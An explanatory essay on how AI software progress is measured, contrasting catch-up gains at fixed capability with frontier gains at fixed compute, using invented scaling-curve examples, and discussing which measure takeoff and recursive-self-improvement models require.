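# Two measures of AI software progress: cheaper old capabilities and stronger frontier models at fixed compute

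## Two ways to measure progress in AI software

AI models get better partly because developers train them with more computing power, and partly because developers learn to get more out of the computing power they have. Researchers call the latter AI software progress. It includes new network designs, new training procedures and better training data. Many papers use the older name "algorithmic progress", which understates the role of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and the newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their runs were tiny by industry standards, so the exact split may not carry over to large models, but the result is a good reason to use the term "software",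 which covers both data and recipes.

Published rates of software progress range from about 2× to about 60× a year. Some of that spread is noise, and some arises because researchers measure different things. The fixed-capability measure, or catch-up rate, is how much less computation it takes today to reach a capability that some model reached a few years ago. The fixed-compute measure is how much more capable a model built with a fixed amount of computation is today. Both measures are sensible, but they can give different results.

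### What goes on the axes

Both measures relate training compute to capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest runs of 2025 used a few times 10²⁶ FLOP. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a doubling in the compute used by the largest runs about every six months since 2010. Because of this growth, charts of AI progress nearly always show compute on a logarithmic scale.

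Capability is much harder to put a number on, and researchers use two kinds of yardstick.

Pretraining loss is the cleaner measure. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. To compute the loss, a researcher runs the model on text that was not in its training data, records the probability p it assigned to each fragment that actually came next, and averages −ln p. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely continuations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for comparing developers' models.

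Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Measured by pretraining loss, there was almost no progress between the two models.

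Capability scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A single benchmark has a short useful life: weak models all score near zero on it, and a year or two later strong models all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by stitching many benchmarks together. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

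score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Then they looked for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale the GPT-4 of March 2023 sits at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 in mid-September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

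Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a simplification. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. The units are also arbitrary, so a gain of 0.3 capability units is hard to interpret. This is one reason researchers like to translate capability gains back into compute.

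### A shift to the left and a shift upward

Suppose a developer fixes one recipe, meaning a set of methods and data, and trains a series of models with more and more compute. Plotting capability against compute gives the scaling curve for that recipe. With a score that combines several benchmarks and a logarithmic compute axis, the curve looks roughly like a straight line. On a single benchmark it has to flatten near 100%, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses an S-shaped curve for the score developers can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute.

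Better software gives a new curve. In an example with invented numbers, the old recipe reaches a score of 120 with 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The new recipe reaches 120 with only 10²³ FLOP and 130 with 10²⁴ FLOP. The curve has moved left by a factor of ten at a score of 120, and up by 10 points at 10²⁴ FLOP. The fixed-capability measure tracks the horizontal shift over time, and the fixed-compute measure tracks the vertical shift.

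Anson Ho draws the same picture in a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter and calls the size of the leftward shift the "compute efficiency gain". Ho warns that the picture is oversimplified because it assumes the old and new lines are parallel.

Tucker and colleagues (2020) named the two shifts before anyone applied the terms to language models. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, which is about methods that need less data, they called the leftward shift the access effect, because more people can reach a given level of performance, and the upward shift the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues applied both terms to compute, but their horizontal axis is money. Their curve therefore moves when either hardware or software improves, because hardware affects how many operations a dollar buys and software affects how much performance those operations produce. The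 cost they cite for training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips, so a fall in price is a high estimate of software progress unless someone adjusts for cheaper hardware.

Studies report the speed of these shifts sometimes as a yearly factor and sometimes as a doubling time. If efficiency grows by a factor g every year, it doubles every

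12 · ln 2 / ln g months.

For the fixed-capability measure, the same figure is the time in which the compute requirement halves.

| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 8× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 27× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 216,000× |

As the last column shows, annual rates of 3× and 60× differ by a factor of 8,000 after three years, which is too large a gap to treat them as rough estimates of the same thing.

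The formula only works on a factor. An upward shift is measured in points per year, so it has to be converted into a compute factor first.

### Effective compute and the experiment nobody ran

That conversion uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain. In the invented example, the old recipe would need 10²⁵ FLOP to score 130, while the new recipe needs 10²⁴, so switching to the new recipe multiplies a developer's effective compute by ten.

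The idea goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by Hernandez and Brown, who were then at OpenAI. They asked how much more efficient it was to train the leading models of 2018 than to scale up the models of 2012 to match their performance. Scaling up could include more compute, the extra parameters and data to go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

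This definition needs a counterfactual. Nobody in 2012 trained a 2012-style model with a budget of 2018 size or larger, so nobody knows what it would have achieved. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite 2012 team could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because no one could observe the answer. They also considered giving modern problems to clever physicists and mathematicians who had never seen modern methods, which they thought would be observable but very expensive.

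In practice, the paper used a number from the other measure, so one measure has stood in for the other from the start. Compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, had fallen 25-fold. The paper multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. But the 25-fold figure measures how much less compute people needed in 2018 to repeat a result from 2012, whereas the definition is about how much more compute people in 2012 would have needed to achieve a result from 2018.

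Hernandez and Brown called the calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper. They argued that 25 was probably too low, because a catch-up figure measures progress only after a capability exists and misses whatever made it possible. They gave the example of Go, where scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. The argument is persuasive, but the 1,000 is a guess, and if the old method could never reach the new level, the factor is infinite. Epoch AI describes a related problem in image classification, where the estimated pace of progress can vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard, because old models need only a bit more compute to reach an easy target but might need any amount to reach a hard one.

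Researchers usually work around the missing experiment by training a family of old-style models at several affordable sizes, fitting a scaling curve and extrapolating it to larger sizes. Hernandez and Brown suggested this themselves. The method is an improvement, but there is no data for the part of the curve that matters most.

### Catch-up, the frontier and the frontier trend

In December 2025, the researcher Aaron Scher compared the two meanings of "algorithmic progress". Catch-up progress measures the time between one model first reaching some capability with a certain amount of compute and another model reaching it with less. Frontier progress measures how quickly better algorithms will raise the best available capability, given some assumption about how compute grows. If compute is assumed to stay flat, this is the fixed-compute measure.

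Scher points out that catch-up can be measured using only release dates, test scores and compute estimates for models that exist. Measuring frontier progress would require results from the hypothetical 2012 team with the giant budget, and if that team had existed, its models would have been the starting point for a catch-up measurement. Catch-up matters to people asking how soon a dangerous capability spreads from a few rich laboratories to everyone else, while frontier progress matters to people asking what happens if AI systems start doing AI research.

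Takeoff models address that second question, using equations to describe how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the work of improving it. To estimate how much improvement a given amount of research produces, these models compare past research effort with past software gains, so they need a measured rate of software progress. A higher rate makes research look more productive. The idea of effective compute also moved from measurement work into takeoff modelling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) traces it from Hernandez and Brown to an economic model that Tom Davidson published in 2023.

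People often mistake a third quantity, the frontier trend, for frontier software progress. The frontier trend, which is the one that makes headlines, is the growth over time in the capability of the best models. Those models have better software than their predecessors and usually more compute, so the trend combines the effects of both.

In Ho and colleagues' 2025 data, the best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better software alone would have added about 0.3 at fixed compute. The remaining 0.25 units would take compute growth of roughly 4.5× a year on their average scaling curve, which is close to the doubling every six months (4× a year) that Pilz and colleagues cite. That agreement is reassuring, but the split is still uncertain. The plausible range for software's contribution is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so software could account for under a fifth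 of the frontier trend or for most of it.

The two measures can differ by much more than that. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that compute at the frontier grew by a factor of close to 5,000, while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency by only 7.5×. Over the same period, the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000, through a mix of shared advances, individual developers' own techniques and the peculiarities of particular models. Progress at the frontier came mostly from more compute, though someone who saw only the 8,000× figure would think software drove everything.

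Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that their published losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is a frontier trend, with loss plotted against release date, and release dates alone can't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

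## When the two measures agree and when they differ

Whether the two measures agree depends mainly on the assumption, flagged by Ho, that better software moves the scaling curve without changing its slope.

### Parallel curves

Write F for training compute and C for capability, and suppose that the scaling curve of a recipe is a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

C = k · log₁₀(F) + b.

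The slope k is the number of points a developer gains by using ten times as much compute. The intercept b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues use the same equation with natural logarithms in their benchmark study.

Now suppose a better recipe raises b by Δb and leaves k alone. At any fixed amount of compute, the score rises by Δb. To find the leftward shift, set the scores of the two recipes equal:

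k · log₁₀(F_old) + b = k · log₁₀(F_new) + b + Δb,

which gives

F_old / F_new = 10^(Δb/k).

The right-hand side does not depend on compute or capability, so the compute saving is the same factor for small and large runs and for easy and hard targets. If we know k, we can convert one measure into the other. With k = 10, a 12-point rise at fixed compute corresponds to a 16-fold fall in the compute needed for any given score.

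When the curves are parallel, it makes sense to describe the state of software with a single efficiency number. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define this number as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. It doesn't matter which level they pick, as long as the curves are parallel. They add that a fuller accounting would allow for gains that vary with scale.

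The two measures can agree even when the lines aren't straight. If the curve has any rising shape and better software acts exactly like g times more compute, the leftward shift is g everywhere, and the fixed-compute gain is also g when converted into compute. The gain in points can still vary a lot, because even a large g adds few points where the curve is flat. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. More efficient training now adds almost nothing to the best score, but it still lets people with smaller budgets catch up.

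### A change of slope

Better software can also change k. For example, again with invented numbers, let x = log₁₀(F) − 20, so x = 3 means 10²³ FLOP and x = 5 means 10²⁵ FLOP. The old recipe follows C = 10x and the new one follows C = 12x + 2.

- To reach a score of 30, the old recipe needs x = 3 and the new one needs x = 2.33. The difference is 0.67 powers of ten, so the score has become 4.6× cheaper.
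- To reach 50, the old recipe needs x = 5 and the new one needs x = 4, so this score has become 10× cheaper.
- With compute fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP, the score rises from 50 to 62. The old recipe would reach 62 only at x = 6.2, which is about 16× more compute.

If the change took a year, three researchers could report software progress of 4.6×, 10× and 16× a year without any of them making a calculation error.

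The three numbers are values of one function. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain from a new recipe as a function f, such that the new recipe with F/f(F) of compute matches the old recipe with F. In the example,

f(F) = (F / 10¹⁹)^(1/6).

This gives 4.6 at 10²³ FLOP, 10 at 10²⁵, and 16 at about 1.6 × 10²⁶, the compute at which the old recipe would score 62. So the fixed-compute figure, once converted, is a catch-up figure for a target that no old-recipe model has reached.

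A different capability scale would not remove the disagreement. On any scale that ranks models in the same order, models with equal scores would still have equal scores, so f would stay the same and only the upward shift in points would change.

A method is scale-dependent if its gain varies with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* contrasts a method worth 2× at both 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP with one worth 2× at 10¹⁵ and 1,000× at 10²⁵. The best-known real case is the replacement of the LSTM, an older language-model design, by the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. When gains grow with scale, the largest runs benefit most, so the fixed-compute rate at the frontier rises above the catch-up rate for a modest old capability.

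When a recipe's gain grows with compute, a single discovery can also look like years of steady progress. Suppose nobody improves on the new recipe, but the frontier budget grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The new recipe now scores 74, and the old one would need 25× as much compute to match it. The measured gain has risen from 16× to 25× with no change in methods.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes the same argument about the Transformer. Suppose it was N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. A study covering those seven years could then report an extra tenfold improvement, or about 39% a year, even if nobody had invented anything after 2018. Byrnes finds it very confusing to call this algorithmic progress. In one sense the gain is real, since a developer who went back to LSTMs in 2025 would lose it. But the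 gain grew because developers bought more compute, and it would have stopped growing if their budgets had.

The slope can also fall, as it would if the new recipe were C = 8x + 14. Reaching a score of 30 would then take 10× less compute than with the old recipe, and reaching 50 would take 3.2× less. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the score would rise from 50 to 54, a gain that would require 2.5× more compute with the old recipe. Both catch-up figures are therefore larger than the figure at fixed compute. Past 10²⁷ FLOP, the old recipe would score higher than the new one.

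Filtering low-quality text out of training data may help small training runs but hurt large ones. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on small samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering improved results at low compute, but unfiltered text gave better results at high compute. Part of the reason is that filters leave less text to learn from. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample, so long runs repeated the same documents many times. For a full archive of 240 trillion tokens (fragments of text), they project that dropping a standard filter could improve results from about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is thousands of times more compute than the biggest runs of 2025 used, and the projection rests on a long extrapolation.

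### Diminishing returns to compute

The conversion factor 10^(Δb/k) has the slope k in the denominator of its exponent. Halving k from 10 to 5 therefore makes a 10-point gain equivalent to 100× the compute instead of 10×. When extra compute adds few points, matching a given improvement in methods takes a lot of compute.

Steep diminishing returns push the fixed-compute factor up relative to the catch-up factor. Suppose the old recipe gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute up to 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 5 points after that. The steeper recipe, C = 12x + 2, scores 62 at 10²⁵ FLOP, which the old recipe would not reach until x = 7.4. The same 12-point improvement therefore equals a 250× increase in compute instead of 16×. The savings at 30 and 50 don't change, because the old recipe reaches both scores by 10²⁵ FLOP.

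The two measures differ here only because the new recipe keeps its 12-point lead at a scale where extra compute helps the old one less than it did before. If the new recipe instead acted like ten times more compute at every scale, it would show the same diminishing returns, and both measures would still give 10×.

Nobody knows how strong this effect is in practice. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) suggests that progress at the frontier without better algorithms might require vast amounts of compute. Scher notes that returns diminish steeply for pretraining loss but is unsure how steeply they diminish on the practical tasks that benchmarks test.

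### Distillation and followers

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It is one use of synthetic data, or model-generated training data. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

In the example, the old recipe needed 10²⁵ FLOP to score 50 and the new recipe needed 10²⁴, so the catch-up factor at 50 was 10×. Adding a distilled model that reaches 50 with 10²³ FLOP raises that factor to 100×. The best model at 10²⁵ FLOP still scores 62, because the strongest model has no stronger teacher to learn from, so the fixed-compute gain at the frontier stays at 12 points, or 16×. Distillation therefore raises the catch-up rate but has little effect on the frontier.

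At smaller compute budgets, the fixed-compute measure includes gains from distillation. At 10²³ FLOP, the old recipe scores 30, the new recipe 38 and the distilled model 50. A researcher who fixed compute at that level would find a 20-point rise, which is also equivalent to 100× more compute. So a fixed-compute study excludes the effect of distillation only if its compute budget is at the frontier.

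Some of the saving arises because researchers usually count only the student's compute. If the teacher was a new-recipe model that scored 50, it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Teacher and student together then used 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the saving over the old recipe drops from 100× to 9×. If the teacher was the 62-point model, the pair used slightly more compute than the old recipe needed to reach 50, so there is no saving. Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward one student overstates what that student required, since the teacher usually exists anyway and can train many students. But these totals also leave out the compute the teacher uses to generate the training data.

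Researchers disagree about whether to include distilled models in estimates of software progress. Ho and colleagues dropped them from their main estimate because they wanted to measure how capability relates to the compute used in the final training run. Scher calls this unprincipled for a catch-up measure, because developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. Both choices are reasonable, because distillation belongs in an estimate of how fast capabilities spread, provided that followers can get access to a teacher model, but mostly doesn't belong in an estimate of frontier progress. Distilled models are hard to identify, because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that even o3, a frontier model at its release, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

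Distillation also ties the catch-up rate to spending at the frontier. Byrnes points out that as the biggest models improve, their small distilled versions improve too, and pass levels of quality that used to require a bigger model. Byrnes offers this as an explanation for the falling cost of running models, but the same reasoning applies to training compute. A developer who trains a bigger teacher model with no new methods can still reduce the training compute that others need to reach old capabilities.

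Followers have another advantage, which Scher calls a proof-of-concept effect. Once one company has reached a new level, others know that it is possible and have a reason to try, and they may also find out how the leader did it. This speeds up the followers but not the leader. Scher doesn't quantify the effect. Secrecy probably weakens it. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

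The table collects the invented cases. Every saving is relative to the old recipe.

| Case | Saving at a score of 30 | Saving at a score of 50 | Score at 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra compute the old recipe would need for that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel shift, C = 10x + 10 | 10× | 10× | 60 | 10× |
| Steeper curve, C = 12x + 2 | 4.6× | 10× | 62 | 16× |
| Steeper curve, with diminishing returns for the old recipe | 4.6× | 10× | 62 | 250× |
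| Steeper curve, plus the distilled model | 4.6× | 100× | 62 | 16× |
| Shallower curve, C = 8x + 14 | 10× | 3.2× | 54 | 2.5× |

Either measure can be larger. Real data combine several possible causes, so the size of a gap doesn't reveal why the measures differ. For example, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports that the compute major developers needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, fell 50-fold, compared with the 7.5-fold gain from shared advances. Distillation could explain part of that difference, and so could the developers' own techniques. The study fitted a single slope to all its models, so it could not show whether scale dependence also contributed.

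### The choice of reference point

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of software progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers trained on ever more compute. Each uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each fragment of text. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but the same models' gain over a Transformer without mixture-of-experts is a constant 2×, so its growth rate is zero.

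The zero is a simplification because it assumes that mixture-of-experts is worth 2× at every scale, whereas Forethought cites later studies in which the gain rises with compute. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. In the invented example, the new recipe's gain over the old one keeps growing as budgets grow, while its gain over itself is always 1×. So fast growth relative to an old design isn't evidence that anyone is still improving on current methods. To find out what its researchers achieved last year, a company should compare its models with last year's recipe.

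Forethought points out that the doubling time of efficiency also depends on the compute level. If the switch to the steeper recipe took a year, efficiency doubled every 4.5 months at a fixed 10²³ FLOP (a 6.3× gain over the year) and every 3 months at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Catch-up studies also start from whichever model reached a capability first, and that model may have used more compute than it needed. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the capability levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with, by the available estimates, far less compute. As Scher says, nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. A commenter on the post suggested reporting one rate for catching up with models that used a lot of compute to make up for weak algorithms, and another for catching up with models from more efficient developers.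 When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which the commenter had also singled out, the median rate stayed the same and the weighted average fell by about a quarter. An inefficient starting model can badly distort the rate for one capability level, but these two did not account for most of Scher's overall result.

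## Which measure the equations of takeoff models need

A takeoff model has at least one number for the state of AI software and an equation for how research changes it. How to measure that number depends on how the model uses it. If the number multiplies the compute of the next big training run to determine how capable the next AI model will be, the fixed-compute measure is the right one. If it determines how many AI workers a company can run on the chips it already has, something close to the fixed-capability measure is better. Some takeoff models use one number for both purposes.

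### The equation the models share

The models discussed here build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

- A is software efficiency, set to 1 at a starting date. If A = 10, each operation does the work of ten operations with the starting software.
- R is the research input per year, which can be human researchers, AI labour, compute for experiments, or money.
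- λ describes how well research can be split among people working in parallel. If λ = 1, doubling R doubles the pace of progress. A lower λ means that researchers get in each other's way.
- β describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.
- θ is a constant that fits the equation to observed growth.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software, θ · R^λ · A^(−β). More research raises this rate, and better software lowers it because the easier discoveries have already been made.

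The returns to software R&D, r, come from the same equation. If research input grows at a steady rate g_R, software growth settles at the rate g_A that keeps R^λ and A^β growing equally fast. That requires λ · g_R = β · g_A, so

r = g_A / g_R = λ / β.

Software doubles r times for each doubling of research input. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r using cumulative input, meaning all research done so far. With λ = 1, integrating the equation shows that A^β is proportional to cumulative research, so r = 1/β. When research input grows exponentially, yearly and cumulative input double at the same pace, so r is the same whichever one is used to define it.

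Once AI systems do the research, r = 1 is the threshold above which software progress accelerates. Suppose chips are fixed and R grows in proportion to A, because better software lets a company run more AI researchers. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is less time if r is above 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers, written over two months, double efficiency, so the company can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in six weeks and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down.

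Experiments also need compute. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set R = L^α · K^(1−α), where L is AI labour, K is compute for experiments, and α is the weight on labour. (This leaves out some constants.) L grows with A but K stays fixed, so the returns fall to r = λα/β. They also make r decline to zero as software approaches its limits.

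Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth of A by the past growth of R, so any error in the measured rate of software progress causes a proportional error in r.

### Software as a multiplier on training compute

Tom Davidson's 2023 model and *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, both compare effective compute with a requirement for automation. With E for effective compute and F for the training compute of the largest run, E is roughly A · F. GATE also gives some credit for letting a model think longer when it is used. The share of work tasks that AI can do is then

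f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (1 − log₁₀(T/E) / Δ)

between a starting share f₀ and full automation. T is the effective compute needed to automate everything, and Δ is the number of powers of ten between the point where automation takes off and T. GATE takes the idea of this gap from Davidson.

T is a number of operations with the starting-date software. A · F is comparable with T only if A measures how much compute the starting-date software would need to match today's largest run. Hernandez and Brown described this counterfactual in 2020. The amount of compute it gives is the fixed-compute gain converted into compute.

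The invented recipes show how using a saving measured at a lower score can lead to wrong predictions about the largest run. Suppose AI can automate some task at a score of 60, which the old recipe (C = 10x) reaches with 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run uses 10²⁵ FLOP and the new recipe (C = 12x + 2), so it scores 62 and can do the task. A modeller who takes A = 4.6, the saving at a score of 30, gets an effective compute of 4.6 × 10²⁵, which is below 10²⁶, and concludes that AI can't yet do the task. A modeller who takes A = 100, the saving at 50 with distillation included, gets 10²⁷ and predicts a score of 70.

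The AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), also multiplies software efficiency by training compute. It defines effective compute as the training compute that present-day methods would need to match the frontier models of a given date. It then maps effective compute to the coding time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. This horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. The model extrapolates the horizon to estimate when AI can take over all of a company's coding.

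After that point, much depends on "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the AI Futures Model, taste improves as effective compute (E) rises. If research effort grows as E^m and training compute is fixed, effort grows as A^m and software grows at a rate proportional to A^(m−β). Better taste alone then accelerates progress if m is greater than β. This feedback comes from AI researchers getting better, and making an old model cheaper to run would not improve their taste. The A in it therefore has to measure how much capability new methods add at the frontier.

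Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the role of A especially clear. They write the time horizon Y as a function of A times training compute:

Y = H(A · F).

(They use the letter F for the function and C for compute.) Differentiating with respect to time gives

d ln Y/dt = γ · (d ln F/dt + d ln A/dt),

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more compute with the same software. Rearranging,

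d ln A/dt = (1/γ) · d ln Y/dt − d ln F/dt.

The fixed-compute measure is the frontier trend in time horizon, converted into compute using the slope of the scaling curve, minus the growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 3.5× a year.

Their main forecast doesn't use that estimate. They assume that experiment compute is the only research input that matters, so software growth settles at λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, the time horizon grows in proportion to both, and the forecast needs only the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. Assuming that only experiment compute matters also rules out a software intelligence explosion, because extra AI labour adds nothing. In an appendix, they add human researchers as an input. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50%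 in the main version.

### Removing the effect of compute growth

These equations assume that A is the same at every scale. If gains depend on scale, A depends on F too, and its growth has two parts:

d ln A/dt = (∂ ln A/∂t at fixed F) + ε · d ln F/dt.

The first part is what new methods add at fixed compute. In the second, ε is the percentage increase in A from 1% more compute with no change in methods. For the switch to the steeper invented recipe, ε is 0.2, so a tenfold larger compute budget multiplies A by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. This is the earlier increase from 16× to 25×, which involved no new discoveries.

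A simulation with fixed compute should include only the first part, measured at the scale of the largest runs, because the second disappears when compute stops growing. A simulation with growing compute should include both and make the second depend on the compute budget. GATE attributes all growth in A to research spending. Its documentation acknowledges that reducing software progress to a single dimension misses how improvements vary with scale.

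Subtracting compute growth from the frontier trend can remove the second part, but only with the right slope. Suppose a developer keeps the new recipe and raises its budget from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so its score goes from 62 to 74. With the new recipe's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase, the gain corresponds to 10× more compute, which leaves nothing to attribute to software. With the old slope of 10 points, it corresponds to 16× more compute, so the extra 1.6× is wrongly counted as software progress. Whitfill and colleagues take their slope from two fairly recent families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so they mostly avoid this problem for recent years. The problem affects them more in the early part of their 2019–2025 data, when models used older methods.

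### Software as a supply of AI workers

In GATE, the number of "digital workers" on a task is the running compute assigned to it divided by the running compute that one worker needs. Both are measured in effective operations, so doubling A doubles the number of workers on every task that AI can already do.

For this purpose, A should measure how much cheaper it has become to run a system of constant capability. GATE uses the same A for training runs and for workers, although software can improve one without the other. For example, storing a trained model's numbers at lower precision makes it cheaper to run but not cheaper to train. Eth and Davidson give an example in which training costs fall more, based on a 2022 DeepMind paper that found model size and training data should grow in proportion. If a new method allows a model to be Z times smaller, it also needs Z times less data. Training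 then gets Z² times cheaper, but running the model gets only Z times cheaper.

Training efficiency and running efficiency have sometimes improved at similar rates. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's work on image recognition, where running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. They expect the two rates to be similar for language models too, since some improvements help training more and others help running more.

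Eth and Davidson also define software in units of workers. Software doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI systems on the same chips. A capability improvement also counts as a doubling if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. A therefore depends on both how much compute each copy uses and what new methods add at the frontier, with capability gains converted into an equivalent increase in copies.

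Using both measures risks counting the same gain twice. A company that learns to train more efficiently can make a cheaper model that is equally good or spend the same compute on a better one, but it can't put the whole gain into both. Eth and Davidson give GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper GPT-3.5, as an example of the first and GPT-4, a more capable successor, as an example of the second.

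Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* proposes one way to split a gain in effective compute. Once AI systems match top human experts, 10× more effective compute might yield 3× more copies, 1.25× more speed and about 1.2 standard deviations higher quality within a profession. The post calls its argument speculative, and the quality estimate rests partly on comparing the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the split helps explain why a given gain in effective compute doesn't produce an equal gain in the number of workers.

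Takeoff models should count distillation as an increase in the number of AI workers. A company in the middle of a takeoff can train student models that are cheaper to run from its own best model, so it gets more workers of nearly the same quality even if its best model doesn't improve. GATE, Eth and Davidson, and Davidson and Houlden all mention distillation as a way to reduce running costs.

Published catch-up rates are still an imperfect fit here. Most track training compute, and they cover capabilities well below the level needed to automate AI research. Prices are closer to running costs, but as Eth and Davidson note, they also reflect cheaper chips and changes in profit margins.

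The fixed-capability measure fits better when the question is how quickly other developers catch up. If a follower has 1/h of the leader's training budget and the compute needed for the leader's current capability falls by a factor g every year, the follower matches it after

ln h / ln g years.

A follower with a budget 100 times smaller than the leader's takes 2 years to reach the leader's current capability if g is 10× a year, and 4.2 years if g is 3× a year. If the follower's budget also grows by a factor q each year, g · q replaces g. GATE can't represent this process because it assumes a single planner directs all investment and leaves out competition between AI companies.

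| What a model needs to know | Suitable measurement | Include distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the next frontier model | Fixed-compute gain at frontier scale, without the effect of compute growth | No, unless frontier models themselves benefit from it |
| Number of AI workers on fixed chips | Fall in running cost at constant capability | Yes |
| Returns r, when feedback comes from more workers | Running-cost gains per doubling of research input | Yes |
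| Returns r, when feedback comes from better workers | Frontier gains per doubling of research input | Mostly no |
| Time for other developers to catch up | Fall in training compute at constant capability | Yes, if they have access to a teacher |

### What the modellers measured

GATE introduces effective compute by citing studies, including Hernandez and Brown's, in which the training compute needed to reach the same benchmark accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. These studies measure progress at a fixed capability, but the model then compares effective compute with a capability nobody has reached.

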